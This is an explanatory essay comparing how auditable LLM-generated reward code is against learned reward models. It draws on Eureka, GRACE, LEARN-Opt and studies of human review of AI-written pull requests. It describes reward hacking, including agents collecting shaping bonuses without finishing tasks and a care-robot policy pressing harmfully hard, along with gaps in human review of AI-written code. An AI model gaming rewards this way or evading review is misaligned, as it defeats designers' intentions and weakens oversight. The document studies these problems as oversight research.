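# Is generated reward code easier to audit than a learned reward model?

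## Reward code, learned reward models and what an audit must establish

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually software that controls a robot or a game character, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, its reward, and training changes the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Only the reward specifies the goal, so an agent trained on a badly chosen reward may learn, often very competently, to do something the designer did not want.

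For a long time, researchers mostly wrote the rules that compute rewards by hand. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey by Booth and colleagues in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% called their own rewards sub-optimal. Two alternatives now remove much of this manual work. A language model can write the reward as a program that people can read (reward code), or engineers can train a neural network on human judgments or demonstrations and use its output as the reward (a learned reward model).

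With either kind of reward, the person who used to write it now mainly checks it, so it matters which kind a person can check. An audit here means examining what a reward computes, whether that matches the intention, and what behaviour it will produce. People can read a program but not a network's weights, which favours code. However, hardly anybody reads generated programs with the care an audit needs, and those who do may still fail to foresee how an agent will respond to them. Most of the examples below come from simulated robots, but the same choice arises in training language models. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, distinguishes explicit rules, such as the accuracy and format checks used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, from reward networks trained on human preferences.

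### Reward functions, returns and policies

At each step the environment is in some state (for a robot: joint angles, speeds, the positions of nearby objects) and the agent picks an action. The agent's learned way of choosing actions is its policy, and one recorded run of states and actions is a trajectory. A reward function is a rule that gives a number, r(s, a), for each step the agent takes. Training does not maximise any single one of these numbers. It maximises the return, their discounted sum over a whole run, or more exactly the return that a policy earns on average, for which Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula:

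J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here π is the policy, E averages over the trajectories that π produces, and γ is the discount factor, set a little below 1 so that later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Anyone who reads a reward function has to consider the discounted sum of rewards, because a small repeated bonus can outweigh a large one-time reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that can collect a bonus of 0.1 per step indefinitely earns 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, which is more than a single reward of 5 for finishing the job. If finishing ends the run, the agent earns more by never finishing.

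Designers judge the trained policy by a measure of success separate from the reward, called the task metric. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study from the Anthropic Fellows Program and the University of Edinburgh, gives the example of a robot that should lift a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The reward function adds up terms for reaching, lifting and holding. The task metric is the share of test runs in which the robot manages the hold, so eight successes in ten give 0.8. Reward design is then a search for the reward function R that maximizes the average value of F(A(R)), where A is the whole training procedure and F is the task metric. The reward need not resemble the metric, as long as agents trained on it score well on the metric.

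### Reward shaping

Using the task metric itself as the reward usually fails because the metric is too sparse. An arm that moves at random will almost never hold a cube still for two seconds, so it keeps receiving zero reward and has nothing to learn from. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards so that the agent learns faster, but it easily goes wrong. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) retells the standard example from a 1998 paper by Randløv and Alstrøm. An agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received a bonus for progress, and it rode in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly instead of reaching the goal.

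Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and pay the agent the discounted change in potential on top of its ordinary reward:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. Over a run of T steps, nearly all of the added payments cancel, because whatever the agent gains on entering a state it pays back on leaving:

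Σₜ γᵗ (γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

As the run gets longer, the first term on the right shrinks to zero (provided Φ is bounded), which leaves −Φ(s₀). That amount depends only on where the run started, so every policy gets the same extra sum. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, and riding in circles no longer gives an advantage.

A reward can look wrong at a single step and still be correct over a whole run. Suppose a shaping reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ = 0.99 and Φ is minus the angle, in degrees, between a cube and its target orientation. A robot hand that leaves the cube 90 degrees off receives 0.99 × (−90) + 90 = 0.9 at every step for doing nothing, which looks like a mistake. Over an endless run, those rewards have a discounted sum of 90, the same as for a hand that turns the cube to its target and keeps it there. The shaping reward therefore doesn't favor idling,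 and a reviewer doesn't need to remove it.

If runs end, the guarantee holds only when the potential at the end does not depend on what the agent did, and designers conventionally set it to zero. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of added reward has the same guarantee without further assumptions about the environment. Reward code from language models generally falls outside the theorem. Bahrpeyma classes generated reward programs as replacements for the task reward, so no original reward remains for the theorem to apply to. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, did have a language model write shaping rewards for sparse tasks, but they state that these rewards are not potential-based and carry no guarantee.

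### Three rewards for one robot hand

Ma and colleagues use a task in which a simulated five-fingered hand has to turn a cube to a target orientation. Their task metric is the number of consecutive successes, where a success is a rotation distance to the target of less than 0.1.

The reward can be a short program. The simulator already stores the cube's orientation, its spin and the positions of the fingertips as variables, so the program doesn't have to interpret images. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about reward code in general. In the Eureka experiments, one program that a language model wrote for object rotation is about twenty lines long. After revision, it adds up three named terms, or reward components. One is for the match between the object's orientation and the target (weight 0.5), one is for the distance from the fingertips to the object (0.3),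 and one is labelled as a penalty on angular velocity (−0.2).

Alternatively, annotators can watch pairs of clips of the hand and mark the better clip in each pair. A neural network with weights θ assigns a reward to every step, and adding these up over a clip τ gives a total R_θ(τ). The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, turns two totals into the probability that an annotator prefers the first clip:

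P(τ¹ ≻ τ²) = exp R_θ(τ¹) / (exp R_θ(τ¹) + exp R_θ(τ²))

Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts θ to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P over the clips they chose. The trained network then scores each step of new runs, and ordinary reinforcement learning uses those scores as the reward. The annotators never had to state why one clip was better. If the preferred clips also happened to show the cube closer to the palm, the network may have learned to reward that closeness, and no document records it. Networks that learn from demonstrations have a similar problem. Yu and colleagues note that several different rewards can explain the same expert behaviour, so the method needs an extra principle to choose among them.

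A vision-language score comes from a pretrained model that rates how well an image or video matches a text description, so it requires no program or annotators for the particular task. RoboCLIP, one of the methods in the survey by Yu and colleagues, converts a sentence such as "a robot hand turns the cube until the red face is on top" and a video of the run into two lists of numbers, and takes their dot product as the reward. MineCLIP, a method for the game Minecraft, estimates the probability that the video fits the goal description rather than one of a set of decoys, subtracts a baseline of one over the number of descriptions, and replaces negative results with zero. The designer can reword the description, but a large neural network does the matching.

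### How a language model writes reward code

Eureka, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write reward code, is the historical model for this kind of system. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calls it the canonical instance.

1. The language model receives a description of the task in ordinary English, together with the part of the environment's source code that defines the available variables. Any existing reward code is left out. The instructions require the new program to return each reward component separately, under its own name.
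2. The model writes 16 candidate programs independently of one another. Some of them crash, but in every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. Each working program trains its own policy in a fast simulator, always with the same learning algorithm and settings.
4. The task metric scores the policies, and the search keeps the program behind the best one.
5. A script summarises that program's training run as text: the values of every component and of the task metric at intervals, with the maximum, mean and minimum. The summary and the program go back to the language model along with some general advice, for instance to rescale, rewrite or discard a component whose value hardly moved. The model then writes the next 16 candidates.

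Ma and colleagues ran five searches per environment, each with five rounds. The winning programs outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Reducing the text summary to the task metric alone lowered the average normalised score by 28.6% on the nine tasks where the researchers tested this. They also cite the programs' readability as an advantage of Eureka, though no step of the automatic loop requires anyone to read one.

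Researchers still use the procedure with models newer than GPT-4. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a Eureka-style baseline that runs on GPT-6 Astra, with only two rounds of two candidates. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reimplements 14 published methods, most of them as variants of the same loop. Some variants screen candidates before training to save computation. Others replace the task metric during the search with a vision-language model's ratings of frames from the policy's runs. Extra rounds bring diminishing returns. The study's likely explanation is that most of the programs are weighted sums and later rounds mostly adjust the weights.

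### Four questions for an audit

An audit of any of these rewards has to settle four questions:

- What does the reward compute?
- Does that match what the designer intended?
- What behaviour does it produce when an agent trains on it?
- If there is a fault, can a person repair it?

Source code directly shows only what the reward computes, and even then it gives the arithmetic without the meaning of the inputs. A reader also has to know what each variable holds, in which units and relative to which point. When Wang and colleagues examined faulty programs written by a language model, one of the two most common problems was a misunderstanding of the environment's interface. Such a program can look sensible because the error is a wrong assumption about what a variable holds.

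The designer's intention is harder to check against, because nobody has written it down in full, and the task metric is no substitute. In one simulated care task in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a policy scored well on the benchmark's own reward for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. On a humanoid robot's walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned over 75% of the benchmark's reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. The raters were only two of the study's own authors, so their judgments carry limited weight, but the force measurement does not depend on them. Without an independent account of what the designer wanted, an auditor could therefore find that a reward program agrees perfectly with the task metric and still miss what is wrong.

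The behaviour that a reward produces also depends on the environment and the learning algorithm, and the reward program contains neither. In one Eureka run in the same benchmark study, on a task where a robot arm presses a button, all eight candidate programs passed the automatic check, but the resulting policies ranged from one that succeeded 89% of the time to one that never succeeded. The other dominant fault that Wang and colleagues report is "reward flooding", in which the agent collects intermediate reward without completing the task. It resembles the problem with the 0.1-per-step bonus above. Their warning sign is a high average reward alongside a low success rate, which nobody can observe until an agent has trained.

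Chance also affects the results, more in some tasks than in others. In a grid world where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, Wang and colleagues attribute about 96% of the variance in results to which program the language model wrote, with an uncertainty interval from 66% to 100%. In the continuous-control tasks they analysed, variation in training and an unexplained remainder had the larger estimated shares. Someone who understood the reward code perfectly could in principle predict most of the variation in results in the grid world, but much less of it for a robot whose results differ from one training run to the next.

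Anyone can change a weight in reward code from 0.3 to 0.1 in a few seconds, whereas a neural network has no line labelled "fingertip distance" to edit. The rest of the repair takes longer. Somebody has to trace the bad behaviour to the right component before making the edit, then train a new policy to find out whether the change removed the fault or shifted it elsewhere.

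## The case that reward code is easier to audit

Supporters of reward code argue that an auditor can find out exactly what a program computes, and that this makes it easier to compare the reward with the intention, predict behaviour and fix faults. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) makes the usual claim that a human can inspect or debug a generated reward because its logic is transparent. With a learned reward network, an auditor has to sample the output just to work out which features of a scene matter.

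A small example shows what the claim amounts to. Suppose a robot arm has to open a drawer that slides out 0.4 metres, and a language model has written this reward:

reward = 0.3 · reach + 1.0 · open − 0.01 · effort

Here reach is exp(−10d), where d is the distance in metres from the gripper to the handle, so it rises towards 1 as the gripper gets closer. The term open is the distance the drawer has slid out, divided by 0.4. The term effort is the sum of the squares of seven motor commands, each between −1 and 1.

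### What a program offers an auditor

An auditor can list every input to a reward program by reading its code. The drawer program reads only the distance to the handle, the drawer's position and the motor commands, so nothing else can change the reward. If a glass stands on the cabinet, an auditor knows without running anything that the robot loses no reward for knocking it over. An auditor can't know this about a network that takes camera images, because any pixel may affect the reward. Even a network that takes simulator variables usually takes all of them, so its input list rules out very little. How quickly an auditor can list a program's inputs depends on its layout. Eureka's programs name every input in the function's first line, and the prompt forbids inputs that the environment does not define. Text2Reward's functions receive the whole environment as one argument, so a reader has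 to search the body for the variables it uses.

A script can log each component of the reward separately. If the total reward climbs while the `open` term stays at zero, the arm is collecting reward for hovering at the handle. Ma and colleagues print a real log of this kind for a simulated humanoid trained to run as fast as possible. The speed term rose from about 1 to 204 during training, while the posture term stayed near 3.3, under 2% of the total by the end. GPT-4 inferred from the log that posture had little effect, rescaled both terms and added an energy penalty. The task score then rose from 3.79 to 4.37. A person could have drawn the same conclusion about posture from those two rows of numbers.

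A vision-language score cannot be split into separate terms. *RDA* (2026), which proposes an agent for reward design, argues that similarity scores make different failures hard to tell apart. For example, a robot arm that never reached the handle may score about the same as one that slipped off it. *RDA* also argues that existing reward-code systems cannot diagnose a fault when different failures produce similar scores. The named components in reward code help only if someone records their values and examines them.

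Reward code usually gives the same output for the same input, so an auditor can rerun it on a recorded trajectory and reproduce any disputed reward. This advantage is limited, because a network with frozen weights is just as repeatable. The advantage is over networks that engineers keep retraining while the agent learns, and over language models that give a fresh judgment at every step. Code that stores a counter or a flag from earlier steps can also give different rewards for the same input.

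Engineers can test reward code on chosen inputs. With the gripper on the handle and the motors off, the drawer reward should be 0.3 when the drawer is shut and 1.3 when it is fully open. Engineers can feed chosen inputs to a network too, but with a formula they can also work out what happens in cases nobody tried. The effort term subtracts at most 0.07 and the reach term adds at most 0.3, so the reward is always higher with the drawer 15 centimetres open (at least 0.375 − 0.07 = 0.305) than with the gripper hovering at a shut drawer. Automatic tests are usually much cruder. The system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) checks that each candidate program runs and that its output has the right shape and type. A drawer reward that added effort instead of subtracting it would pass those checks.

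Reviewers can check changes to reward code line by line. If somebody raises the weight on reach from 0.3 to 3.0, a standard comparison tool shows one changed number, and a reviewer can see that approaching the handle now counts for three times as much as opening the drawer. Xie and colleagues print successive versions of a cube-stacking reward with the added and deleted lines marked. Retraining a network changes most of its weights at once, and a reviewer could not tell from a list of those changes which behaviours had gained or lost reward.

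### Eureka's white-box claim and the PushBlock comparison

Ma and colleagues call Eureka's programs "white-box", in contrast to the black-box rewards that networks learn from demonstrations and to pretrained models that output a single number. Xie and colleagues likewise describe neural reward models as not interpretable and their own programs as highly interpretable. *EvoNav* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, gives the reason more directly than either, saying that code promotes interpretability because it allows explicit definitions of the components. All of these arguments are about code as a format, so they would apply equally to a clear program and a confusing one.

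Ma and colleagues offer one concrete comparison, for PushBlock, a simulated task in which two robot hands push two blocks to separate goals. In an appendix, they set the benchmark's human-written reward beside one from Eureka. They describe the human program as difficult to parse, with many commented-out sections that suggest trial and error, and they call the generated program clean, interpretable and suited to later inspection and editing. The human function takes 39 inputs, compared with 5 for the generated one.

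However, only 14 of the human function's 39 inputs affect the reward. The function also decides when to restart a run and counts successes, which the generated function does not do, and it computes a penalty on the actions that it never adds to the total. The reward is the sum of three terms: one for keeping the right hand's fingertips near the right block, one for keeping the left hand's fingertips near the left block, and one for keeping both blocks near their goals. When Ma and colleagues give human rewards to Eureka as a starting point, they first remove code that doesn't affect the reward. Doing the same here would have made the comparison fairer.

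The generated program is easy to read, and reading it turns up a probable fault. It takes a single object position. It rewards that object for being near the left goal and also for being near the right goal, and it rewards both hands for staying close to it. The human program tracks two blocks. Anyone who knows the task could spot the missing block in a minute or two, which is just what supporters of reward code promise. But the appendix presents the program as a model of clarity and does not mention the mismatch. (The program may still have trained a usable policy, since Eureka selects by the task metric.)

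In *Text2Touch*, Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) had five language models write rewards for a four-fingered robot hand that rotates objects by touch. They compared the best program from each model with a reward that human engineers had tuned. The human reward uses 66 environment variables in 111 lines, while the generated ones use 5 to 12 variables in 24 to 43 lines. Field and colleagues present this as an improvement in interpretability.

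Shorter programs take less time to read, but the counts don't show whether a reader would find a fault. In simulation, policies trained on the short programs turned the object further than those trained on the longer reward (5.3 to 5.5 rotations per run, compared with 4.9), but their runs ended sooner (after 23 to 24 seconds, compared with 27). Runs end before the 30-second limit when the hand has strayed too far from the task. An auditor would want to know whether some term in the longer reward had kept the object steadier, and could not learn that from the short program alone.

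Evidence from ordinary software also suggests that the PushBlock reward may seem neat more because the human program was untidy than because generated code is generally easier to read. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) compared human-written code with code from language models across 2,735 scenarios from public software and programming exercises. Overall readability was broadly similar, although the kinds of problem differed.

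### GRACE: reward code from expert demonstrations

Comparing Eureka's or Text2Reward's programs with learned reward models mixes up the format of the reward with the information behind it, since only the programs start from a written task description. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, come closer to separating the two. Their method performs inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward from expert behaviour, but it produces a Python program where earlier methods produce a network. It works in three phases:

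1. A language model reads some expert trajectories and writes a first set of reward programs. Each should give high values to expert states and low values to other states, which come mostly from an agent that acts at random.
2. An evolutionary search improves the programs. It picks a program, favouring those with high fitness, and shows the language model the source code, examples of states that the program scored badly and the rewards it gave them. The model writes a corrected version, and the search keeps the fittest programs.
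3. An agent trains on the best program. Its runs join the negative examples, because they may reveal states that the reward wrongly favours, and the search starts again.

The fitness of a reward r is a standard measure from earlier work on neural rewards:

f(r) = E_expert[ log D(s) ] + E_other[ log(1 − D(s)) ], where D(s) = exp r(s) / (exp r(s) + π(a|s))

D(s) is an estimate of the probability that state s came from the expert, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in that state. If π(a|s) is 0.5, a reward of 2 gives D = 0.94 and a reward of −2 gives D = 0.21. A program therefore scores well when it gives expert states much higher rewards than other states.

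In BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions, eight expert trajectories per task were enough for the programs to rank every expert state above the negative ones in held-out data. Sapora and colleagues then trained agents on these programs, on the true rewards, and with GAIL, a method that trains a network to tell expert behaviour from the agent's. They made the same comparison in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The table shows some of the results, with success rates for BabyAI and average returns for MuJoCo. GPT-4o wrote the programs in these results.

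| Task | True reward | GRACE program | GAIL network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI: open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| BabyAI: open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| BabyAI: one reward for many tasks | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| MuJoCo: Hopper (one-legged robot) | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,056 |
| MuJoCo: Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 6,521 |

The programs did well on little data, whereas GAIL had 2,000 expert trajectories per task in BabyAI and 200 in the MuJoCo results shown. On Humanoid the network did better, and Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model struggled with the long lists of numbers that describe that robot. The matching-door task is a warning for auditors because a program that perfectly sorted the recorded states produced agents that succeeded less than half as often as agents trained with the true reward.

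The third test used Android phones. The method used 8 to 12 demonstrations per task in the Clock app to evolve reward programs that read the text description of the screen. Agents then trained with these programs on three AndroidWorld benchmark tasks, such as entering a timer.

*GRACE*, listed for ICLR 2026, describes its rewards as code that people can inspect and verify. It supports this with printed programs and statistics on how often later programs reuse functions from earlier ones. After about ten generations, the search mostly reused old functions instead of writing new ones. Reuse could save an auditor work, since one checked function may serve several tasks, but the reuse statistics don't measure how well people can inspect or verify the code.

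The printed programs are more informative, though they vary widely in quality. The timer reward is a good example of readable reward code. It gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 for typing the leading digits correctly and 100 for the exact time. A comment explains that the exact digits count as success even if the timer has not started, so a reader can decide at once whether the task should also require starting it. The printed edits to a BabyAI reward are just as clear. An early version gives the full 100 as soon as the agent stands next to the target, and a later one gives it only if the agent also faces the target.

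The Hopper reward is much harder to audit. Its inputs have names like state[0] and state[5] because Sapora and colleagues gave the language model no description of the environment. (*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* avoids this by first having a language model match each index to a variable name.) Worse, a comment describes a strong bonus for negative values of state[0], labelled as typical of the expert, but the line beneath it subtracts reward for them. In total, the program subtracts 2.5 from the reward when state[0] is −1 and 2 when it is +1, so it penalises the expert's typical values more heavily. A reviewer can establish this from the source code in ten minutes, but one who trusted the comments would believe the opposite.

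### Whether anyone tested a reader

The Eureka, Text2Reward and GRACE papers say reward code is interpretable because it is code. None of them tested that claim or measured how well people audit reward code.

In Eureka's user study, 20 students compared two videos of a running humanoid and did not judge any code. In Text2Reward's feedback experiments, the users saw only videos and learning curves. Xie and colleagues did check 200 generated programs by hand. They found errors, such as references to attributes that do not exist, in 10% of the 100 programs written with a worked example in the prompt and 13% of the 100 written without one. But they counted a program as correct if it ran without error, so one that rewarded the wrong behaviour would still count as correct.

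Xie and colleagues also used the source code to explain training results, which is the closest any of the three papers comes to an audit. In a door-opening task, for instance, programs written with a worked example trained worse policies than programs written without one. The researchers read the code and found that the worse programs left out a reward for the change in the door's position. This diagnosis is useful, and they could not have made it so directly by inspecting a network. But they already knew which programs had done badly when they looked for the reason, and an auditor who reads a reward before training does not have that information.

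## The case that generated reward code escapes human review

Source code helps an auditor only if somebody reads it. Ma and colleagues wanted Eureka to automate reward design without human supervision while remaining compatible with human oversight. Its programs allow oversight in that anyone can open them. The opposing view is that hardly anyone does, and that an unread program protects a designer no better than an unreadable network. This argument does not assume that language models hide anything, since unread code can also contain ordinary mistakes, such as the missing second block in Eureka's PushBlock reward.

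### Thousands of programs, selected by score

Eureka runs five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 candidate reward programs. That makes 400 programs per task, or 11,600 for all 29 tasks. At five minutes per program, a reviewer would need about 33 hours for one task and 24 forty-hour weeks for all of them. Nobody has to read any of the programs, because the task metric alone selects the winner.

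Field and colleagues generated 2,000 reward programs for their robot-hand task alone. They tried each of the five language models with four styles of prompt, and ran five searches of 20 programs for each combination. To save computation, they trained each candidate for only 150 million simulation steps. They then retrained the best program from each combination for 8 billion steps, so the runs they used to choose programs were less than 2% as long as the final ones.

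In these searches a person at least defines the score. LEARN-Opt, the system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, automates that too. The user supplies only an English description of the system and an objective, such as opening a cabinet door. The rest runs automatically:

1. A language model writes eight candidate rewards, and a simulator trains a policy on each.
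2. The language model decides how to measure success, writes a function that computes this measure from the recorded runs, and writes another function that ranks the candidates. It does this three times, which gives three separate judges.
3. The judges vote. The winning program and its measurements go back to the language model, which writes the next eight candidates.

The researchers ran this procedure ten times on each of five tasks, with at least 40 candidates per run, for a total of at least 2,000 reward programs. Each run also uses six generated functions to judge the programs, and the automatic checks on those functions confirm little more than that they execute. If one of three judges measured the cabinet door's movement in the wrong direction, the other two could outvote it, but a mistake shared by two judges would decide the result.

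Afterwards, the researchers tested the winning rewards with their own measures, such as average forward speed for a running robot. The best of ten runs was often good, but on average the winning rewards did worse than the simulator's standard reward on all five tasks, as did those from a version of Eureka. The paper therefore calls for running LEARN-Opt several times and keeping the best result. But the researchers used their own measures to pick the best of the ten runs, and someone relying on LEARN-Opt alone would have no human-written measure to pick with.

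### Reading only the final program

Supporters of reward code can reply that nobody needs to read all 11,600 programs, because discarded candidates do not control a robot. Only the reward behind the final policy needs review, which for Eureka means one program per task, or 29 in all.

Final programs are also short. The winning robot-hand rewards were 24 to 43 lines long, which was typical. Across all the rewards that Field and colleagues trained, the average length ranged from about 23 lines for Llama 3.1 to 45 for DeepSeek-R1. They also report Halstead volume, which measures a program's size by multiplying its total number of symbols by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct symbols. A program with 100 symbols, 32 of them distinct, has a volume of 500. The human-written reward had a volume of 2,576, while the best generated ones ranged from 211 to 994.

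Simpler code probably helps reviewers. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions. The developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

Reviewers need to read the winner of a large search more carefully than a typical candidate. If one program in a hundred gets a top score only because of a flaw in the task metric, the chance of at least one such program among 80 independent candidates is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. Among 400, it is about 98%. Real candidates are not independent, because later rounds build on earlier winners, but a larger search still makes such a program more likely. A search that keeps the highest score favours programs that exploit flaws in the metric, so reviewers have to understand the metric as well as the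 reward.

A short program may also depend on code elsewhere. In the robot-hand task, the generated rewards could include a success bonus and a penalty for ending a run early. The language model could scale both, but its prompt did not include the conditions that triggered them. The environment also set a new target each time the hand completed a small rotation. When the prompt didn't include the bonus and penalty as variables, none of the five language models produced a reward that solved the task. Someone who read only the 24 to 43 lines of reward code would see the names of these two variables without learning what triggers them. Even experts make mistakes with very short reward functions that don't depend on code elsewhere.

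Even so, a reviewer could read one program and the environment code around it in perhaps a few hours. The volume of code means that nobody can review the whole search, but it doesn't show that people neglect to review the final program.

### How people review AI-written software

No one has published a count of how many reward designers read the programs they use. The nearest large body of evidence comes from GitHub, a website where developers share code and propose changes to it. Other people can inspect and comment on a proposed change, called a pull request, before the project accepts it.

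In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents, all from projects with at least 100 stars. About 61% received no review. Of the rest, 59% received reviews only from AI tools. People reviewed about 16% of all the pull requests, 1,316 without AI reviewers and 4,034 alongside them.

That share is an imprecise measure of how many changes people read. It misses anyone who inspected a change and approved it without comment, because Duma and colleagues could count only recorded activity. It also includes people who may not have inspected anything. Of the human comments on these pull requests, 28% were instructions to an AI agent, for example to fix a formatting error, and 7% were commands to other automated tools. The rest included substantive criticism but also notes such as "lgtm", short for "looks good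 to me".

Low human participation might also have little to do with AI. To check this, Duma and colleagues compared AI-written and human-written changes in projects that had both. The figures in the table are shares of each group's pull requests.

| Reviewers | AI-written, all projects (33,596) | AI-written, shared projects (9,616) | Human-written, shared projects (5,574) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None recorded | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
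| AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Any person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared projects, people took part in reviewing about 30% of changes, whether a person or an AI had written them. Subtracting these projects from the total leaves 23,980 AI-written changes, of which people reviewed only about 10%. The overall rate therefore seems to be low in large part because of which projects agents work in, not because reviewers ignore AI-written code in particular. The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so it can't establish the cause.

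AI authorship seems to change what reviewers do. People reviewed human-written changes without AI reviewers almost three times as often as AI-written ones. Instructions to agents made up 26% of people's comments on AI-written changes, compared with under 2% of their comments on human-written changes.

Review habits have also changed quickly. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tracked pull requests that projects had merged, or accepted into their code. In mid-2025, over half of the merged AI-written changes had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for human-written changes. This is the best evidence against the idea that people accept AI-written code without reviewing it.

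Agarwal and colleagues found that in 40% of cases, the only person who examined an AI-written change was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. The figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. AI-written changes had more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counted as an independent reviewer, and less if not. The same question arises in reward design, where the person who starts a search is often the obvious person to check its result. That person knows the task well, but already has a good score and a reason to move on.

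Human review comments are less likely to lead to immediate changes when the code was written by AI. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects, each about a particular block of code. In 6,519 of them, a person began the review of code written by an AI agent. These conversations were 11.8% longer on average than people's reviews of human-written code. After the first round of human comments, 17.5% of them had led to a related change, compared with 47.6% for human-written code, though two thirds of the conversations about AI-written code continued and some produced changes later.

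Longer conversations are not necessarily more careful. In a 16-turn example that Zhong and colleagues print, a reviewer asks an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent agrees, but when the reviewer asks where the new pull request is, it replies that it cannot create one. In 94% of the 928 conversations where AI tools reviewed AI-written code, an agent was reviewing its own work, so these reviews were rarely independent.

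### When no author can explain the code

A reviewer who doesn't understand a colleague's code can ask why the colleague wrote it that way. In Zhong and colleagues' data, such questions made up 31% of people's opening comments on human-written code but only 17% on AI-written code.

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, asking matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 65% initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. If they were unsure about one part of a change and had no time to verify it, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. The most common reason to approve human-written code was that tests covered the risky behaviour, whereas 55% relied mainly on their own reasoning through the critical cases when approving AI-written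 code.

Most respondents said AI-written changes were harder to approve. Of the 158 who did, about 30% mentioned unclear intent or doubts about whether anyone understood the code. One complained that "there's no author intent to appeal to" and that the reviewer had to work out the reason alone.

These are reports of what people do, and actual behaviour may differ. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, for example, telling developers that AI had written a revision had no statistically supported effect on whether they accepted it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same survey, uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when generated code arrives without a rationale, validation or an owner. By this account, even a correct change can be hard to review.

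Reward code often omits the reason for a number. *LLM-Enhanced Self-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Step E-Commerce Payment Fraud Risk Detection* (2025) describes a language model that writes rewards for a payment-screening agent. The paper concedes that such rewards have a degree of "black-box" behaviour, even though they are ordinary code. One of its printed programs multiplies the reward by 1.2 at the first stage of screening and by 0.9 at the second. The paper explains that these multipliers reflect businesses' preference for catching fraud early.

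A reader can calculate that the first stage counts for a third more than the second, but cannot find out why it should be a third and not a tenth, because no engineer chose the figure. If the reward is negative when the code applies the multiplier, it also increases the penalty for an early mistake, and the reader might ask whether anyone intended that. The paper's remedy is to put business definitions and objectives into the prompt. A reviewer can then compare the code with a written statement of its intended purpose, but that statement doesn't justify the numbers.

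Language models can give reasons for the reward code they write. Field and colleagues report that one of their five models, o3-mini, wrote extensive comments linking its choice of each weight to the results of the previous round. Many human engineers leave much less. But reviewers have to verify generated comments too, and in GRACE's Hopper reward a comment described the opposite of what the next line did. Training logs are a better source because, if someone keeps them, a reviewer can check whether a component had the values cited to justify an edit.

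### How far the software evidence applies to reward code

GitHub's figures cannot be used to estimate how many reward programs go unread, because reviewing a pull request differs from reviewing a reward program. A pull request may change many files in a large project. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 40% of those who found AI-written changes harder to approve said the changes missed the project's context and constraints, which was the most common complaint. Another 27% mentioned large changes or volume. A reward program is usually one function and depends on less surrounding code, although the bonus and penalty in the robot-hand task show that it may not be self-contained. A laboratory about to run a policy on an expensive robot also has a stronger reason to read the reward than a volunteer has to read a minor software change.

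Other differences make reward code harder to review than ordinary software. A software reviewer can often run a change and compare its output with a known correct answer, but the effect of a reward appears only after training, which may take hours or days. A bug in a rarely used part of ordinary software may do little damage, whereas training steers an agent towards any state in which the reward is mistakenly high. Once training has finished, the policy runs without the reward code, so the people who use the policy may never have a reason to read the code.

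### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

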